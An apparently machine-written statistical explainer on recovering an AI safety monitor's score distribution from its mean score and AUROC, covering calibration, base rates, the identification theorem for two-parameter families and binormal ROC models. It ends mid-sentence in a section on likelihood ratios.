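# Recovering a classifier's score distribution from its mean score and AUROC, and what safety monitor reports lose by giving only those two numbers

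## Scores, thresholds and the two summary numbers

A safety monitor is a classifier that reads a prompt, a model's response or an AI agent's action and scores it for harm, so that a person or another program can deal with the high-scoring items. Testing a monitor produces thousands of scores, which reports often reduce to the mean score and the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. The question is whether a reader can recover the distribution of scores from these two numbers alone, meaning how many items scored near 0, near 1 and in between.

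A classifier's mean score and AUROC do not generally determine its score distribution, because many different distributions share the same two values. They determine it only under two further conditions. The scores have to be calibrated, so that 30% of the items scored 0.3 are harmful, and likewise at every other score. The reader also has to assume that the distribution belongs to a particular two-parameter family, a set of curves such as the beta or the logit-normal in which two numbers specify each member. For a broad class of such families, *Identification of distributions for risks based on the first moment and c-statistic* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and Petkau, 2024) proves that no two members of the same family share both the mean and the AUROC. The paper comes from clinical risk prediction, where the AUROC is called the c-statistic. A reader cannot check either condition from the mean and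 AUROC alone.

### What a score is

Most monitor scores run from 0 to 1, but a number in that range need not be a probability. OpenAI describes the category scores of its moderation models as the model's confidence that the content belongs to the category. It returns a separate yes-or-no flag, and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model. The content filters in Amazon Bedrock work differently. According to AWS's *Score definitions*, their score measures how strongly the content matches a type of harm and not how sure the model is, and it takes only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Nothing in that definition implies that four in five items scored 0.8 are harmful. (The success rates in dangerous-capability evaluations also lie between 0 and 1, but they measure how often a model completes a task.)

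The mean score and AUROC also depend on what counts as one item. The monitor in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) scores an agent's work in chunks and flags the whole trace, the record of one run, if any chunk crosses a threshold. In its test set of 6,282 traces, about 21% of all chunks are harmful, but 45% of traces contain at least one harmful chunk. A mean or an AUROC computed over chunks is therefore a different quantity from one computed over traces, even for the same monitor and data.

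### Ten items

In this invented example, a monitor scores ten prompts, four harmful and six benign. It uses only three score values, so the counting is short.

| Score | Items | Harmful | Benign | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| All | 10 | 4 | 6 | 40% |

Someone has to choose a threshold, and the monitor then flags every item that scores at or above it. At a threshold of 0.75, the monitor flags three of the four harmful prompts, so the true-positive rate (TPR, also called recall) is 3/4. It also flags one of the six benign prompts, so the false-positive rate (FPR) is 1/6. The threshold in use, together with its TPR and FPR, is the monitor's operating point. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 flags the last harmful prompt and raises the TPR to 1, but the monitor now flags four of the six benign prompts, which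 raises the FPR to 2/3.

The ROC curve plots these pairs as the threshold moves, with FPR along the bottom and TPR up the side. Here it starts at (0, 0), where the monitor flags nothing, passes through (1/6, 3/4) and (2/3, 1), and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything. AUROC is the area under this curve. If straight lines join the points, it is 5/6, or about 0.83.

Counting pairs gives the same AUROC. Four harmful and six benign prompts make 24 harmful-benign pairs. A pair counts as 1 if the harmful prompt has the higher score and as half if the scores tie. Each of the three harmful prompts at 0.75 scores higher than five benign prompts and ties with one, which gives 5.5 each, or 16.5 together. The harmful prompt at 0.25 scores higher than two benign prompts, ties with three and scores lower than one, which gives 3.5. The total is 20 out of 24, or 5/6.

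That count depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves the AUROC at 5/6, but the mean drops from 0.4 to 0.2 and a threshold of 0.75 no longer flags anything. *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth Labelings?* (2017) makes the same point, and adds that the measure is undefined when every item belongs to one class, because there are no pairs to compare. For example, a monitor run only on benign traffic has a mean score but no AUROC.

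McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, give a third way to read the AUROC, as one minus an average false-positive rate (FPR). The average is taken over thresholds set at the harmful items' scores, one for each item. In the example, with ties again counting half, the FPR is 1/12 at each of the three harmful prompts scored 0.75 and 5/12 at the one scored 0.25, so the average is 1/6. The AUROC therefore gives weight both to the threshold at 0.75, which operators might use, and to the one at 0.25, which few would use because it would flag about half the benign traffic.

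### Base rate and precision

The base rate m is the share of harmful items in the population the monitor scores. It is 0.4 in the ten-item test. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly harmful, which is three out of four at the 0.75 threshold.

TPR and FPR do not involve the base rate. As Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, explains, each is a ratio within one class, so the ROC curve of a whole population stays put when the proportions of the two classes change. A finite sample will wobble around it. Precision does depend on the mix:

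precision = m × TPR / (m × TPR + (1 − m) × FPR)

Suppose the same monitor runs on traffic in which 1% of prompts are harmful, with the same kinds of harmful and benign prompts as before. The AUROC stays the same, as do the TPR (3/4) and FPR (1/6) at the 0.75 threshold, but precision at that threshold falls from 75% to about 4%.

Real detectors show the same drop. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki tested a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026). At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) works through a hypothetical deployment of 100,000 interactions with a defence that stops 90% of attacks. The defence's precision varies more than tenfold with the base rate, while the underlying detector's AUROC would stay the same.

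Test sets seldom have the same base rate as live traffic, often by design. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) draws about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks and keeps harmful and benign items close to half and half, because a monitor that flags everything would look good on a test made only of harmful items. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share.

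### Calibration and the mean score

The last column of the table shows that the invented monitor is calibrated, meaning that the share of harmful prompts at each score equals the score. In symbols, P(harmful | score = p) = p for every score p that occurs.

If a classifier is calibrated, its mean score equals the base rate. The four prompts scored 0.75 add 4 × 0.75 = 3 to the sum of the scores, and three of them are harmful. The four scored 0.25 add 1, and one of them is harmful. At each score level, the scores add up to the number of harmful prompts, so the scores of all ten prompts sum to 4, and the mean score and base rate are both 0.4. The same is true of any calibrated classifier, for any number of items and any spread of scores.

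A mean score that matches the event rate does not imply calibration. If every 0.25 in the table becomes 0.15 and every 0.75 becomes 0.85, eight of the ten scores change, but their sum is still 4 and their order is the same, so the mean is still 0.4 and the AUROC is still 5/6. The scores are no longer calibrated, because only 75% of the prompts scored 0.85 are harmful. This is why the short answer above has to include calibration. When the mean score matches the event rate, clinical statisticians call it mean calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) ranks this as the least strict of four standards. The definition used here, agreement at every score, is the third, which the paper calls moderate calibration.

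A good AUROC is not evidence of either property. Van Calster and colleagues compare two cardiovascular risk models, validated on two million British patients, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. The first was well calibrated, but the second gave risks that were too high. At the usual 20% threshold, the first picked out 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the second picked out 206. Scores can also become better calibrated without changing the AUROC. Hu recalibrated language models used as content moderators by temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of every score (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by one fitted constant. Calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6, and no decision changed. Dividing by a positive constant preserves the order of the scores, so the AUROC cannot change either.

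Now go back to the traffic with 1% harmful prompts. Harmful prompts in the example average 0.625 and benign ones 0.25, so the mean over everything is

mean score = 0.625 × m + 0.25 × (1 − m)

At m = 0.4 this gives 0.4. On a half-and-half test set it gives 0.44, and on the 1% traffic 0.25. Taking that last figure for the base rate would overstate the amount of harm by a factor of 25. The monitor has not changed, but it is no longer calibrated for this traffic, where about 4% of the prompts it scores at 0.75 are harmful rather than 75%. Someone who knew the new base rate could correct this by changing the 0.75 scores to 0.04 and adjusting the 0.25 scores to match. That would lower the mean to 0.01 without changing the order of the prompts or the AUROC.

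All of this assumes that only the proportions change. When the kinds of item change, the AUROC can change too, even if nothing is wrong with the scores. *Model-Based ROC Curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2021) gives an example in which a risk model's AUROC falls from 0.740 to 0.641 when the model is applied to a population whose members differ less from one another, although it stays perfectly calibrated. The equivalent for a monitor is a test set with more borderline material. When Abbasi and colleagues held the attack rate at 2% and varied only the share of hard benign cases, the precision of the detector described above ranged from 0.039 to 0.117.

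Papers on monitors also use "calibration" to mean choosing a threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a jailbreak detector by scoring a set of benign prompts, choosing a tolerable false alarm rate, such as 1% or 5%, and placing the threshold so that only that share of the prompts scores above it. This sets an operating point without changing the scores. The scores of a detector calibrated this way need not be probabilities, and when they aren't, the mean score has no particular relation to the base rate.

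### Three distributions under one name

"The score distribution" can mean the distribution over all items, the harmful items, or the benign items. These three distributions look quite different in the ten-item example.

| Score | All items | Harmful only | Benign only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 40% | 75% | 17% |

The mean score in a report usually describes the first of these columns, and the AUROC compares the other two. A reader needs to know how much of the pooled distribution lies above the threshold to estimate the workload of human reviewers, and how much of the harmful distribution lies below it to estimate the number of missed attacks.

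For a calibrated monitor, the pooled score distribution determines the harmful and benign distributions, and with them the TPR and FPR at every threshold. Let f(x) be the density of the pooled scores, which for calibrated scores is known as the risk distribution. By Bayes' rule, the density is x·f(x)/m among harmful items and (1 − x)·f(x)/(1 − m) among benign items. In the table, for example, 40% of all prompts score 0.75, and 0.75 × 0.4 / 0.4 gives the 75% in the harmful column. For an uncalibrated monitor, a reader would need the harmful and benign distributions separately, plus the base rate to combine them.

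A heavy-tailed distribution has more extreme values than a normal distribution, but this definition is hard to apply to scores that can't go below 0 or above 1. Converting the scores to log-odds removes those limits. A score of 0.75 becomes 1.1, 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.9999 becomes 9.2, and the usual comparison with a normal distribution then works. A rougher test is to check how much of the distribution is close to 0 or 1. The upper tail of the benign scores matters most in practice, because a monitor held to a 1% false-positive rate has its threshold where the top 1% of benign scores begins.

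A multimodal distribution has several peaks, often because the items are of several kinds. If casual chat scores around 0.02 and legitimate questions about computer security score around 0.4, the benign distribution has two peaks. Peaks can also form when a monitor gives almost every item a score close to 0 or close to 1. The number of peaks can also depend on the scale. For example, a normal distribution on the log-odds scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 3 has one peak, but the same scores have two peaks on the scale from 0 to 1, one near each end.

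## When the mean and AUROC determine a score distribution

The score distribution of a calibrated monitor determines its mean score and AUROC. Sadatsafavi and colleagues proved a result in the opposite direction, from the two numbers to the distribution. They wanted this because newer methods for choosing the sample size of a study on a risk model need the distribution of predicted risks. According to the documentation of their software package, *mcmapper*, published reports seldom give that distribution but usually give the average risk and the c-statistic.

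### The theorem

Let F(x) be the share of items that score x or lower, where scores range from 0 to 1. The theorem applies when the scores are calibrated, F has no jumps or flat stretches between 0 and 1, and F belongs to a family of distributions in which any two quantiles are enough to identify the distribution. Under these conditions, no two members of the family have both the same mean and the same AUROC.

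F jumps where many items have exactly the same score and is flat over ranges that contain no scores. It has both jumps and flat stretches for the Amazon Bedrock filter scores, which take only six values, and for the ten invented prompts. For a monitor that returns scores with many decimal places, approximating F as smooth is usually harmless.

Two quantiles determine a score distribution in the logit-normal family, where the log-odds of the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A quantile is the score below which a given share of the items falls. Suppose half the items score below 0.1 and 90% score below 0.3. Converting these scores to log-odds gives two linear equations, −2.20 = μ and −0.85 = μ + 1.28σ, whose only solution is μ = −2.20 and σ = 1.05. The same reasoning works for any family made by shifting and stretching one fixed curve on the log-odds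 scale.

For the beta family, a different argument shows that two distinct distributions share at most one quantile. The density of Beta(α, β) is proportional to x^(α−1)·(1 − x)^(β−1), where α and β are positive. The logarithm of the ratio of two such densities is a constant plus a multiple of log x plus a multiple of log(1 − x). This has at most one turning point, so the densities cross at most twice. Their cumulative curves meet at 0 and at 1. If they also met at two scores in between, the densities would have to cross at least three times, which is impossible.

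### The proof

The proof turns both numbers into areas. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the mean is the area above the curve F, so the area below it is

∫F(x) dx = 1 − m

Together, the mean m and the AUROC c determine the area below the curve F². Suppose we draw one harmful item and one item from the whole population. With probability m, the second item is also harmful, and the two are equally likely to score higher. With probability 1 − m, it is benign, and the harmful item scores higher with probability c. Overall, the harmful item scores higher with probability m/2 + (1 − m)c.

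That probability is also the average of F over the harmful items, whose density under calibration is x·f(x)/m. Integration by parts turns this average into (1 − ∫F²)/(2m). Setting the two expressions equal gives

∫F(x)² dx = 1 − m² − 2m(1 − m)c

If two different members of the family, F₁ and F₂, have the same mean, the areas below their curves are equal, so neither curve can lie above the other everywhere and they must cross. They cross exactly once, because any point where they meet is a shared quantile and two different members share at most one. Let F₁ be the curve that is higher to the left of the crossing and lower to the right, which means it has more items at both extremes.

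The difference between the squares factors as

F₁² − F₂² = (F₁ − F₂)(F₁ + F₂)

The term F₁ − F₂ is positive to the left of the crossing and negative to the right, and the two areas cancel because the means are equal. The term F₁ + F₂ increases from left to right, so it gives more weight to the negative part. The integral of the product is therefore negative, so the area under F₁² is smaller than the area under F₂². By the formula above, F₁ has the higher AUROC. Two different members with equal means therefore have different AUROCs, and the more spread-out one has the higher AUROC.

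The proof assumes calibration when it uses x·f(x)/m as the density of the harmful scores. Without calibration, the AUROC does not determine the area below F², so the proof fails at that step even if the family is correct.

### The AUROC as an average gap between scores

If the scores are calibrated, an identity links the AUROC to the distances between scores. Let H and L be the higher and lower scores of two items drawn at random from the whole population. The chance that the higher-scoring item is harmful and the other benign is H(1 − L), and the chance of the reverse is L(1 − H). The first minus the second is H − L, the distance between the scores.

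Averaged over all pairs, H − L is E|X − X′|, where X and X′ are the scores of two items drawn independently. Statisticians call it the Gini mean difference. A random pair contains one harmful and one benign item with probability 2m(1 − m). Among such mixed pairs, the monitor puts a share c in the right order and 1 − c in the wrong order, so 2c − 1 equals the average gap divided by 2m(1 − m). Rearranged:

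c = 1/2 + E|X − X′| / (4m(1 − m))

Ties add nothing to either side of the identity, so it also holds for scores with only a few values. In the ten-item example, 20% of the prompts score 0, 40% score 0.25 and 40% score 0.75. The average gap is 2 × (0.2 × 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.32. Dividing by 4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.96 gives 1/3, and adding 1/2 gives 5/6, the same AUROC as counting pairs. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) derive the same relation by calculus in *A multi-locus predictiveness curve and its summary assessment for genetic risk prediction*.

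For a calibrated monitor, then, the mean score measures the location of the score distribution and the AUROC measures its spread. Stern's *The Risk Distribution Curve and its Derivatives* (2009) quotes the statistician Frank Harrell, who judged a risk model by how far it "goes out on a limb while still maintaining calibration". A model that gives everyone the average risk is calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.5. To get a higher AUROC and stay calibrated, it has to move scores away from the average.

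However, the AUROC measures spread only relative to the mean. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (Stern, 2021) compares two populations whose risks are evenly spread over an interval 0.02 wide. The AUROC is 0.668 when the interval runs from 0 to 0.02, and 0.507 when it runs from 0.49 to 0.51. The average gap is the same in both, but m(1 − m) is about 25 times larger in the second. The AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate if the harmful and benign distributions stay fixed, but with calibrated scores, moving the pooled distribution changes them too.

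When harm is rare, a classifier can have a good AUROC even if most of its scores are close together. Wei and colleagues simulated a million people with a disease prevalence of 1.6%. In the most predictable of their four disease models, two people drawn at random differed in risk by only 1.9 percentage points on average. That average gap is 0.599 of its maximum possible value, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.80.

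Readers more used to standard deviations can convert approximately. Stern (2023), in *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models*, worked out the AUROC for uniform, triangular and half-sine risk distributions and found nearly the same straight line for all of them:

c ≈ 1/2 + 0.28 × SD / (m(1 − m))

Beta distributions follow this line up to an AUROC of about 0.75 and then fall below it. The conversion is inexact because the ratio of the average gap to the standard deviation depends on the shape of the distribution. Stern shows that for any calibrated scores, the mean score of the harmful items minus that of the benign items equals SD²/(m(1 − m)). In the ten-item example this difference is 0.625 − 0.25 = 0.375, so the standard deviation is 0.3. If a report gave the two class means, readers could therefore calculate the standard deviation of a calibrated monitor's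 scores exactly, whatever the shape of the distribution.

The mean can't be swapped for another measure of location. Sadatsafavi and colleagues give counterexamples for the median and the mode, and the identity makes such cases easy to build. For the median, one example is a lopsided distribution with median 0.5 that spreads half the items evenly below 0.5 and lets the other half taper off towards 1. Reflecting it, by replacing each score x with 1 − x, leaves the median, every gap and m(1 − m) unchanged. The two distributions therefore have the same median and AUROC, but their means differ. For the mode, Beta(1, 2) and Beta(0.7, 6.25) both have their highest density at 0 and an AUROC of 0.80, but their means are 0.33 and 0.10.

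### The Lorenz curve

Economists have long used the same measure of spread for incomes. A Lorenz curve plots the share of all income that the poorest 10%, 20% and so on receive. Perfect equality gives a diagonal line, and inequality makes the curve fall below it. The Gini coefficient G is twice the area between the diagonal and the curve. *The mth Gini index estimator* (2025) gives the equivalent form G = E|X − X′|/(2m).

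For a monitor, scores take the place of incomes. In the ten-item example, the lowest-scoring 60% of prompts hold 25% of the total score. Because the scores are calibrated, those prompts also include 25% of the harmful ones, which is one out of four. The Gini coefficient is 0.32/0.8 = 0.4. Substituting G into the identity gives

c = 1/2 + G / (2(1 − m))

The factor 1 − m appears because the Lorenz curve of calibrated scores compares harmful items with all items, while the ROC curve compares them with benign items only. Gasparini and Sacchetto (2020), in *On the definition of a concentration function relevant to the ROC curve*, show that a Lorenz curve compares a distribution f(x) with its "length-biased" version, x·f(x)/m. Calibration makes that version the score distribution of the harmful items. When harm is rare, almost all items are benign, so the two comparisons nearly coincide. At a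 base rate of 1%, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a Gini coefficient of 0.79, close to 2c − 1 = 0.80.

The "Gini score" that machine-learning papers often report is different from the Gini coefficient of the scores. For yes-or-no outcomes, the Gini score is the AUROC in another form, usually 2c − 1. Brauer and Wüthrich (2025) stress in *Gini Score under Ties and Case Weights* that it depends only on the ranking, while the Gini coefficient also depends on the scores' values. The factor 1 − m links the two only if the monitor is calibrated.

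Lorenz curves also show that the theorem's condition on families is restrictive. If two distributions have equal means and their cumulative curves cross once, one Lorenz curve lies entirely inside the other, so the areas under them differ, which restates the theorem geometrically. Two distributions with equal means and crossing Lorenz curves therefore can't both belong to a family that meets the condition. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, study competing predictors of the same outcome and remark that Lorenz curves that do not cross are very rare in practice. If the same holds for monitors, two well-calibrated monitors tested on the same items will seldom both fit one such family. Assuming that a monitor's scores come from a particular family is thus a substantial claim about the monitor.

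### Recovering a beta distribution by hand

The family Beta(1, β) is simple enough to work through on paper. Its cumulative curve is F(x) = 1 − (1 − x)^β, and its mean is 1/(1 + β). The average gap is twice the area below F(1 − F):

E|X − X′| = 2 × (1/(β + 1) − 1/(2β + 1)) = 2β / ((β + 1)(2β + 1))

Dividing by 4m(1 − m), which is 4β/(β + 1)², gives

c = 1/2 + (1 + β) / (2(2β + 1))

For β = 9 the mean is 0.10 and the AUROC is 1/2 + 10/38, or 0.763.

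A reader of a report has to work backwards from a mean of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.763 to find α and β. The mean of a beta distribution is α/(α + β), so a mean of 0.10 makes β nine times α, and only their sum is still unknown. If the sum is 5, the distribution is Beta(0.5, 4.5) and its AUROC is 0.835, which is too high. If the sum is 20, the distribution is Beta(2, 18) and its AUROC is 0.698, which is too low. Narrowing the interval between 5 and 20 leads to a sum of 10, which gives Beta(1, 9).

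Stern calculated AUROCs for beta distributions numerically, but a known formula for their Gini mean difference leads to an exact expression:

c = 1/2 + g(α)·g(β) / (2√π · g(α + β)), where g(x) = Γ(x + 1/2)/Γ(x + 1)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Increasing either α or β lowers this value. With the mean fixed, α and β increase together, so the AUROC falls steadily as their sum rises. The search above therefore has only one possible result.

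From Beta(1, 9) a reader can work out how the calibrated monitor performs at any threshold. The share of items that score above a threshold t is (1 − t)^9, which is 4.0% at t = 0.3. Bayes' rule then gives a TPR of 15%, an FPR of 2.8% and a precision of 37%. At t = 0.5 the monitor would flag about one item in 500. These figures don't appear in the report, and they depend on the assumption that the distribution is a beta.

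Rounding causes limited error in this example. An AUROC reported as 0.76 could be anything from 0.755 to 0.765, so α + β could be between about 9.8 and 10.9. The straight-line conversion is less accurate. Beta(1, 9) has a standard deviation of 0.090, which the line converts to an AUROC of 0.781 instead of 0.763.

### Logit-normal and probit-normal scores

The mean of a logit-normal distribution has no closed-form formula, so the parameters have to be found numerically. One method is to pick a trial σ, find the μ that gives the reported mean, calculate the AUROC, and raise σ if the AUROC is too low or reduce it if the AUROC is too high.

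The probit-normal family is similar, but it replaces the log-odds with the inverse of the normal cumulative curve Φ. A score of 0.5 becomes 0, for example, and 0.975 becomes 1.96. If the transformed scores are normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean score is Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)). A reported mean therefore gives μ directly for any trial σ. When the mean is 0.5, as it would be for a calibrated monitor on a half-and-half test set, μ is 0 and the AUROC has a formula too:

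c = 1/2 + (2/π)·arcsin(σ / √(2(1 + σ²)))

An AUROC of 0.75 then gives σ = 0.64. When σ = 1, the AUROC is 5/6 and the scores are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1. The beta family gives the same distribution, Beta(1, 1), for a mean of 1/2 and an AUROC of 5/6.

The R package mcmapper automates this. Its main function takes a mean, a c-statistic and the name of a family, and returns the family's two parameters. According to the manual, Sadatsafavi's *Mapping First Moment and C-Statistic to the Parameters of Distributions for Risk*, the functions for the beta, logit-normal and probit-normal families combine numerical integration with a search over both parameters. For the logit-normal, the "meansolve" option replaces this joint search with two one-parameter searches. A generic function accepts any two-parameter cumulative curve and can return an answer for it, but the theorem guarantees that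 this is the only answer only if the family meets the theorem's conditions.

*mcmapper* includes an example based on a model that predicts which hospital patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate. In a validation sample from London, 43% of patients deteriorated and the c-statistic was 0.77. If the predicted risks are calibrated and follow a logit-normal distribution, the package returns μ = −0.361 and σ = 1.184. With those parameters, the median risk is 0.41 and about 11% of patients have a risk above 0.75. Assuming a beta distribution instead gives roughly Beta(1.55, 2.06), with about 10% above 0.75, so the choice of family makes little difference at that threshold here.

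Sadatsafavi and colleagues tested the algorithms in a simulation and had numerical problems when the AUROC was below 0.51 or above 0.99. The theorem still holds in those ranges, but the curves are hard to compute with. Near 0.5, the distribution narrows to a spike at the mean. With a mean of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.51, for example, α is about 900 and β about 8,000. Near 1, almost all the scores are close to 0 or 1, and F is nearly a step function. The upper limit matters more for safety monitors because developers aim for AUROCs close to 1.

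### Shapes the families can and cannot take

Choosing a family also limits the shapes the recovered distribution can have. A beta density has a single hump between 0 and 1 if α and β are both above 1. If α is at most 1 and β is above 1, it is highest at 0 and falls steadily. If both are below 1, it rises towards both ends, with a trough between them. For a mean m of 0.5 or less, the shape changes from a hump to a steady fall at an AUROC of (3 − m)/(4 − 2m), and from a steady fall to a trough at (2 + m)/(2 + 2m). These boundaries come from the formula for Beta(1, β) and its mirror image.

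| Mean score | Single hump | Highest at 0, then falling | Peaks at both 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | AUROC below 0.833 | never | above 0.833 |
| 0.10 | below 0.763 | 0.763 to 0.955 | above 0.955 |
| 0.01 | below 0.751 | 0.751 to 0.995 | above 0.995 |

The bottom row matters for monitors on live traffic. Suppose 1% of the traffic is harmful, and a calibrated monitor scores half of the attacks near 1 because they contain a giveaway. If the other attacks are harder to spot, the AUROC could well be 0.97. The density of a beta distribution with a mean of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.97 falls steadily as the score rises from 0 to 1, so it doesn't show the cluster of attacks scored near 1.

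A logit-normal density falls to zero at 0 and 1 and has one or two peaks in between. Two peaks are possible only if σ is greater than √2 (about 1.41), and they always lie on opposite sides of 0.5. A probit-normal density has a single peak if σ is below 1 and rises towards both ends if σ is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, the density is flat or slopes in one direction.

None of the three families can therefore reproduce the benign traffic described earlier, with casual chat near 0.02 and security questions near 0.4. A logit-normal can't have both of its peaks below 0.5, and the other two families can have two peaks only at the ends of the score range. They also couldn't reproduce a third cluster of obvious attacks near 0.95.

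The choice of family also affects how common extreme scores are. On the log-odds scale, a logit-normal has normal tails by definition, while a beta distribution's tails are eventually heavier than normal and decay at rates set by α and β. Matching the mean and the AUROC uses both parameters, so the tails cannot be adjusted separately.

The theorem does not rule out several peaks or heavy tails. If someone knew, for example, that a monitor's log-odds scores had three peaks in fixed proportions, they could shift and stretch that curve to make a new family, and the mean and AUROC would again determine exactly one member. But they would have to get the three-peaked shape from other data, such as a histogram of the monitor's scores on similar traffic.

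## What AUROC says about the ROC curve under the binormal model

The beta and logit-normal families describe the pooled scores of a calibrated monitor. An older approach models the harmful and benign scores separately and needs no calibration, because it uses only the order of the scores. The binormal model, its usual form, assumes that some increasing transformation makes each group's scores normally distributed. The ROC curve then has two parameters, and the AUROC gives only one equation for them. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 might therefore catch three quarters of attacks or only one in six at a 1% false-positive rate.

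### The model and its two formulas

Radar engineers developed ROC analysis during the Second World War. A receiver's output fluctuates even when no aircraft is near, so an operator who reports every reading above some level will have both a detection rate and a false alarm rate. Salmon's introduction *ROC Curve and Precision-Recall* (2026), which cites Peterson, Birdsall and Fox's 1954 theory of signal detectability, treats this kind of decision as a hypothesis test in which the two kinds of error are false alarms and misses.

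If the noise is the sum of many small disturbances, it is roughly normal. A signal of constant strength adds the same amount to every reading, which shifts the normal curve without widening it, while a signal of varying strength also widens it. For a safety monitor, benign items correspond to noise and harmful items to noise plus signal.

The binormal model requires only that some increasing transformation make both classes' scores normal, since such a transformation leaves the ROC curve unchanged. The original scores can't be normal because they lie between 0 and 1. The textbook chapter *Chapter 13 Binormal model* remarks that this point causes much confusion. If the benign scores vary smoothly, some increasing transformation will always make them normal, so the assumption is that the same transformation also makes the harmful scores normal.

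On the transformed scale, let the benign scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and the harmful scores mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁. A threshold t then gives

FPR = Φ((μ₀ − t)/σ₀) and TPR = Φ((μ₁ − t)/σ₁)

The first equation gives t = μ₀ − σ₀·Φ⁻¹(FPR). Putting that into the second gives the ROC curve:

TPR = Φ(a + b·Φ⁻¹(FPR)), where a = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ₁ and b = σ₀/σ₁

Here a is the distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations of the harmful scores, and b is the standard deviation of the benign scores divided by that of the harmful scores. If both axes show Φ⁻¹ of the rates, the ROC curve becomes a straight line with intercept a and slope b.

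The AUROC follows from a subtraction, as *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) shows. Take a random harmful score minus a random benign one. The difference is normal with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance σ₀² + σ₁², and the AUROC is the probability that it is positive. Dividing through by σ₁ gives

AUROC = Φ(a/√(1 + b²))

For any b, some value of a produces the reported AUROC, so many different curves have the same AUROC. If we assume equal spreads, then b = 1 and a = √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC), so the AUROC determines the whole curve.

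### Three curves with an AUROC of 0.95

| b | Spread of the scores | a | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Harmful twice as wide as benign | 1.84 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 1 | Equal | 2.33 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 2 | Benign twice as wide as harmful | 3.68 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.006 |

A value of b near 0.5 could arise if benign traffic is all much alike while attacks range from blatant to well disguised. The blatant attacks score far above nearly all benign items, so the monitor still catches them when the threshold is very high. A value near 2 could arise if the attacks follow one template while the benign traffic includes crime fiction, chemistry homework and questions about malware. The top 1% of benign items then outscore about five in six attacks.

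At a 10% FPR the three monitors catch almost the same share of attacks. The one with b = 0.5 does better than the others at lower false-positive rates and worse at high ones. Even at a 50% FPR it misses 3% of attacks, compared with about one in 10,000 for b = 2. *On the Binormal Predictive Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve for the Joint Assessment* describes curves with b below 1 as skewed towards the left-hand axis of the plot and those with b above 1 as skewed towards the upper axis. An operator who can review only 1% of benign traffic cares about the left-hand edge.

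One operating point is often enough to determine b. If a report gives an AUROC of 0.95 and a TPR of 0.75 at 1% FPR, the two formulas have only one solution, b = 0.5 and a = 1.84. This works whenever the FPR of the reported point is below 1 − AUROC, because the TPR then falls steadily as b rises. The table suggests that a point at 10% FPR would be much less useful here.

### Equal spreads with heavier tails

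Equal spreads determine the curve only if the scores are also normal. Hanley (1996) describes a proposal by Diamond to use two logistic distributions of equal variance instead. The logistic density looks much like the normal density in the middle but has heavier tails, which fall off like e^(−x) rather than e^(−x²/2).

Suppose the harmful scores have the same logistic distribution as the benign ones, shifted up by δ. Then at every threshold

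TPR/(1 − TPR) = θ × FPR/(1 − FPR), where θ = e^δ

The constant θ is what medical statisticians call the diagnostic odds ratio, which *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* defines at each cut-off as the odds of a positive test among cases divided by the odds among controls. In most models it changes with the cut-off. In this one it stays the same, and integrating the curve gives

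AUROC = θ/(θ − 1) − θ·ln θ/(θ − 1)²

An AUROC of 0.95 requires θ of about 66. The TPR is then 0.88 at 10% FPR, close to the binormal values. At 1% FPR it is 0.40, against 0.50 for the equal-spread binormal. At 0.1% FPR it is 0.06, against 0.22, so the binormal calculation would overstate the number of attacks caught more than threefold.

In the far tail of the logistic pair, the TPR is close to 66 times the FPR, so cutting false alarms by another factor of ten also removes almost nine tenths of the remaining detections. Under the equal-spread binormal model, detections fall more slowly because the highest scores come overwhelmingly from harmful cases.

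### From the slope of the curve to the risk

The slope of the ROC curve shows how harmful the items at a given score are. Lowering the threshold by a small step raises the TPR by the harmful density at that score times the step, and the FPR by the benign density times the step. The slope is therefore the ratio of the two densities, the likelihood ratio. The textbook chapter *Chapter 7 Proper ROC models* points out that this is true whatever the distributions are. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the likelihood ratio by the odds of harm in the whole population gives the odds of harm at that score:

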